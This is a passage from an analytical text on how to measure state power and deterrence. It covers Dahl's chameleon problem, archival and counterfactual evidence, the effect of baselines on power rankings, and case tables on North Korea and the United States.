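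Both explanations can be partly true. A modest threat may be enough to deter a government that only mildly wants to attack, and a threat that lasts for decades may lead a government to stop thinking about attacking at all. Kitchen describes how the existing order could also shape what governments want, so that they never seriously consider an alternative.

Dahl met a similar problem when he and two colleagues used only votes to rank 34 American senators by their influence over the Senate. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would rank first without influencing anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A state that mostly wants things to stay as they are can look powerful in the same way, because things often stay as they are.

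### Evidence that can tell the explanations apart

Archives are the most direct evidence, because they may show that leaders wanted to attack and why they held back. Soviet documents made public in the 1990s show that in 1949 Stalin turned down requests from Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, to invade the South, partly because he feared that the United States would intervene. He agreed early in 1950. The border was not peaceful in 1949, but Stalin's caution prevented a full-scale invasion that year.

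Such records have gaps. Governments rarely record ideas that nobody proposed, so archives show immediate deterrence more often than general deterrence. Leaders may also give their colleagues a respectable reason for caution rather than the real one. The archives most relevant to current policy are also closed.

Changes in commitments also provide evidence about deterrence. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in mid-1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left the country out when he described the American defence line in the Pacific. North Korea invaded that June. After the war the United States signed a defence treaty with the South and kept troops there, and the North has not invaded again. This is what we would expect if American commitments deterred the North. But between Stalin's first refusal to approve an invasion and his consent, the Communists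 also won the Chinese civil war and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, so the American withdrawal may not have been the only cause of the invasion.

The best comparisons use commitments that changed for reasons unrelated to the danger of attack, such as a budget cut or an election. Otherwise, protection can appear to cause attacks even when it prevents them. Suppose that great powers protect only states in serious danger, and that protection reduces those states' risk of attack from 10 to 4 per cent a year. If unprotected states face a risk of 2 per cent, protected states will be attacked twice as often, even though protection has prevented more than half of the attacks they would have faced.

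A state may also begin a probe or a deployment and then abandon it. Khrushchev's order turning back his missile-carrying ships in 1962 is better evidence of American influence than the absence of any ships would have been, because they were on their way to Cuba until the United States announced the quarantine. A probe is less informative if its purpose is unknown, because a patrol that crosses a border and withdraws may have met more resistance than it expected or learned what it came to learn.

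It also helps to concentrate on opponents known to be hostile, as Healey (2024) argues about cyberattacks. A fall in the number and severity of all incidents may show that defences have improved, but it is weak evidence of deterrence. A fall in attacks by determined states would be stronger evidence, though it could also have another cause, such as a hostile government moving its hackers to a different target.

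Kitchen suggests using simulations, such as war games, where the record provides too little evidence. Players act as the governments involved and respond to each other's moves, which can reveal responses that planners had overlooked. But the players are still guessing what a foreign government would do, so games are better for finding possible responses than for estimating *p*₂.

### How the baseline changes a ranking

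Suppose the existing order favours state A. Over ten years, A tries to keep what it has on 20 issues and succeeds on 19. Without its threats, it would have succeeded on 15. A also demands two changes and gets one, which it would not have got without threats. State B demands ten changes and gets four, one of which would have happened without its threats.

| What is counted | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
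| Changes obtained | 1 | 4 |
| All the outcomes it wanted | 20 | 4 |
| Outcomes it owed to its threats | 5 | 3 |

Counting only changes makes B look four times as powerful as A, because it leaves out the four things that A kept only by making threats. A looks five times as powerful as B if it gets credit for everything that stayed as it wanted, but 15 of those 20 outcomes needed no threat. Dahl's comparison puts A ahead by five to three, but even that score makes sense only if the issues are about equally important, since a dispute over fishing should count for less than one over a capital city.

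The numbers also depend on the baseline. Suppose B's gains include an island that A legally owned. B's later warning to A not to retake it counts as preserving if the baseline is present possession, but as imposing if the baseline is legal title. If a ranking does not specify its baseline, either state can move up or down in it without any change in what the two can make each other do.

### What North Korea and the United States can block and impose

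A more useful record would have a separate entry for each issue and opponent. Each entry would show whether the state was trying to block a change or impose one, what happened, how likely that outcome was without the state's threats, and how much harm the state could do to its opponent for refusing.

North Korea is a good test because its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States. In January 1968 it seized the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, and took its crew prisoner. Baldwin remarked that aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons might help to deter a nuclear attack but could be irrelevant to rescuing the *Pueblo* at short notice. An attack to free the crew might also have killed them. North Korea still has the ship, but it released the crew after 11 months, once an American general had signed an admission of spying that he had just publicly disowned.

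The table uses present possession as the baseline, so "block" means preserving what a state had at the time.

| Who sought to influence whom | Issue | Aim | What happened | What the threats contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, the United States | Admission over the *Pueblo*, 1968 | Impose | An American general signed it | Nearly everything: the United States would not otherwise have signed |
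| North Korea, the United States | Attack on the Yongbyon reactor, 1994 | Block | No attack | Probably a good deal, though a diplomatic agreement also became possible |
| North Korea, South Korea | Propaganda loudspeakers at the border, 2015 | Impose | The South turned them off | Something, but the North also expressed regret for a mine explosion |
| North Korea, the United States | Better terms on sanctions by the end of 2019 | Impose | The deadline passed without them | No visible concession |
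| United States, North Korea | Giving up nuclear weapons, since 2006 | Impose | North Korea has kept them | Sanctions made refusal more expensive |
| United States, North Korea | Another invasion of the South, since 1953 | Block | No invasion | Probably much in the early years; harder to judge later |
| United States, Soviet Union | Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Impose | The Soviet Union removed them | A great deal, alongside American concessions |
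| United States, Russia | Full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Block | Russia invaded | Too little to prevent it |
| United States, Iran | Settlement on enriched uranium, 2025–26 | Impose | None by early December 2026 | Bombing delayed the programme without producing a settlement |

North Korea has been better at blocking what the United States wants than at making it grant anything valuable. It did force Washington to sign the *Pueblo* admission, but Washington gave up little because it had already disowned the document. The Yongbyon case is more important. The Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb the reactor, and its defence secretary, William Perry, later wrote that an attack would probably have led to a war in which South Korea suffered heavily. North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, but much of Seoul was within range of its artillery. An index that counts guns or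 soldiers but not their locations would leave out this source of power.

The American entries are also mixed. A resource index would put the United States far ahead of North Korea in every row, even those where the United States failed. These results do not make the two states equally powerful. The United States appears in disputes across several continents, while North Korea's entries all concern the Korean peninsula, its own weapons or the sanctions against it. In Dahl's terms, American power has a much wider scope and affects more states. The list of nine episodes also omits everything the United States obtained without a dispute.

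Korea since 1953 shows why counting years without an invasion is a poor way to measure deterrence. North Korea has not invaded the South again, and the United States has not invaded the North. A method that credited a state with every year its opponent did not invade would give North Korea and the United States 73 successes each. Either may have deterred the other for all of that time or only part of it.

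Threats over Ukraine raise the same difficulty. Nye (2023) recalls that from December 2021 onwards President Biden warned Putin of severe sanctions, and that Russia invaded anyway. When the United States and its allies armed Ukraine, Putin raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons. This did not stop the aid, though it may have affected which weapons arrived and when. NATO did not send troops to fight, but Biden had ruled out sending American troops before the invasion. Putin's later threats cannot explain that decision, although Russia's nuclear arsenal may have influenced it.

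### Status quo and revisionist states

Scholars often call states that accept the existing order "status quo" powers and those that want to overturn it "revisionist". According to power transition theory, a dominant state arranges the international system to suit itself, and a rising state that dislikes the arrangement may go to war to change it. Balance-of-power theory puts more weight on strength than on whether a state accepts the order, because any state that becomes too strong may try to dominate the rest.

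*The Balance of Power and War* tests these theories on data from 1816 to 2014, using CINC scores. Within a pair of states, the stronger one was more likely to start a confrontation, as balance-of-power theory predicts. But very unequal pairs had fewer confrontations, which fits power transition theory better. The chapter treats these findings as contradictory, but both could be true, because the stronger state may start most confrontations even if very unequal pairs have few of them. In both tests, relative power made very little difference to the predicted chance of a confrontation, so a resource index such as CINC is a poor way to identify revisionist states.

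Devereaux (2023), in *Collections*, applies the "status quo" label to a broad coalition led by the United States. In the past, weaker states usually united against whichever power seemed about to dominate, because they kept more independence if nobody won. Devereaux considers it unusual that many countries today have not done this to the United States. The coalition makes American power hard to measure. If its members want the same things as Washington, many outcomes will suit the United States without its having influenced anyone. But the United States also helped build the institutions that members now want to keep, so some of their agreement may result from earlier American influence.

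The labels are hard to apply because they refer to what a government wants, which outsiders have to infer from what it does. A revisionist state that is afraid to act behaves much like a satisfied one. Judging states by their behaviour instead brings back the dispute about baselines, as with Taiwan and Crimea.

Most large states also want to preserve some things and change others. Lind expects China to promote its own ideas about trade, human rights and technology standards whether or not it seeks territory. The United States defends many existing borders and alliances, but in 2026 it sought ownership of Greenland and urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Calling a state revisionist about a particular issue is more accurate than calling the whole state revisionist.

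The label can be hard to apply even to a single issue. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un renounced North Korea's long-standing goal of peaceful reunification with the South, which could suggest that he had accepted the division of Korea. But in the same speech he said the constitution should provide for occupying the South if war broke out.
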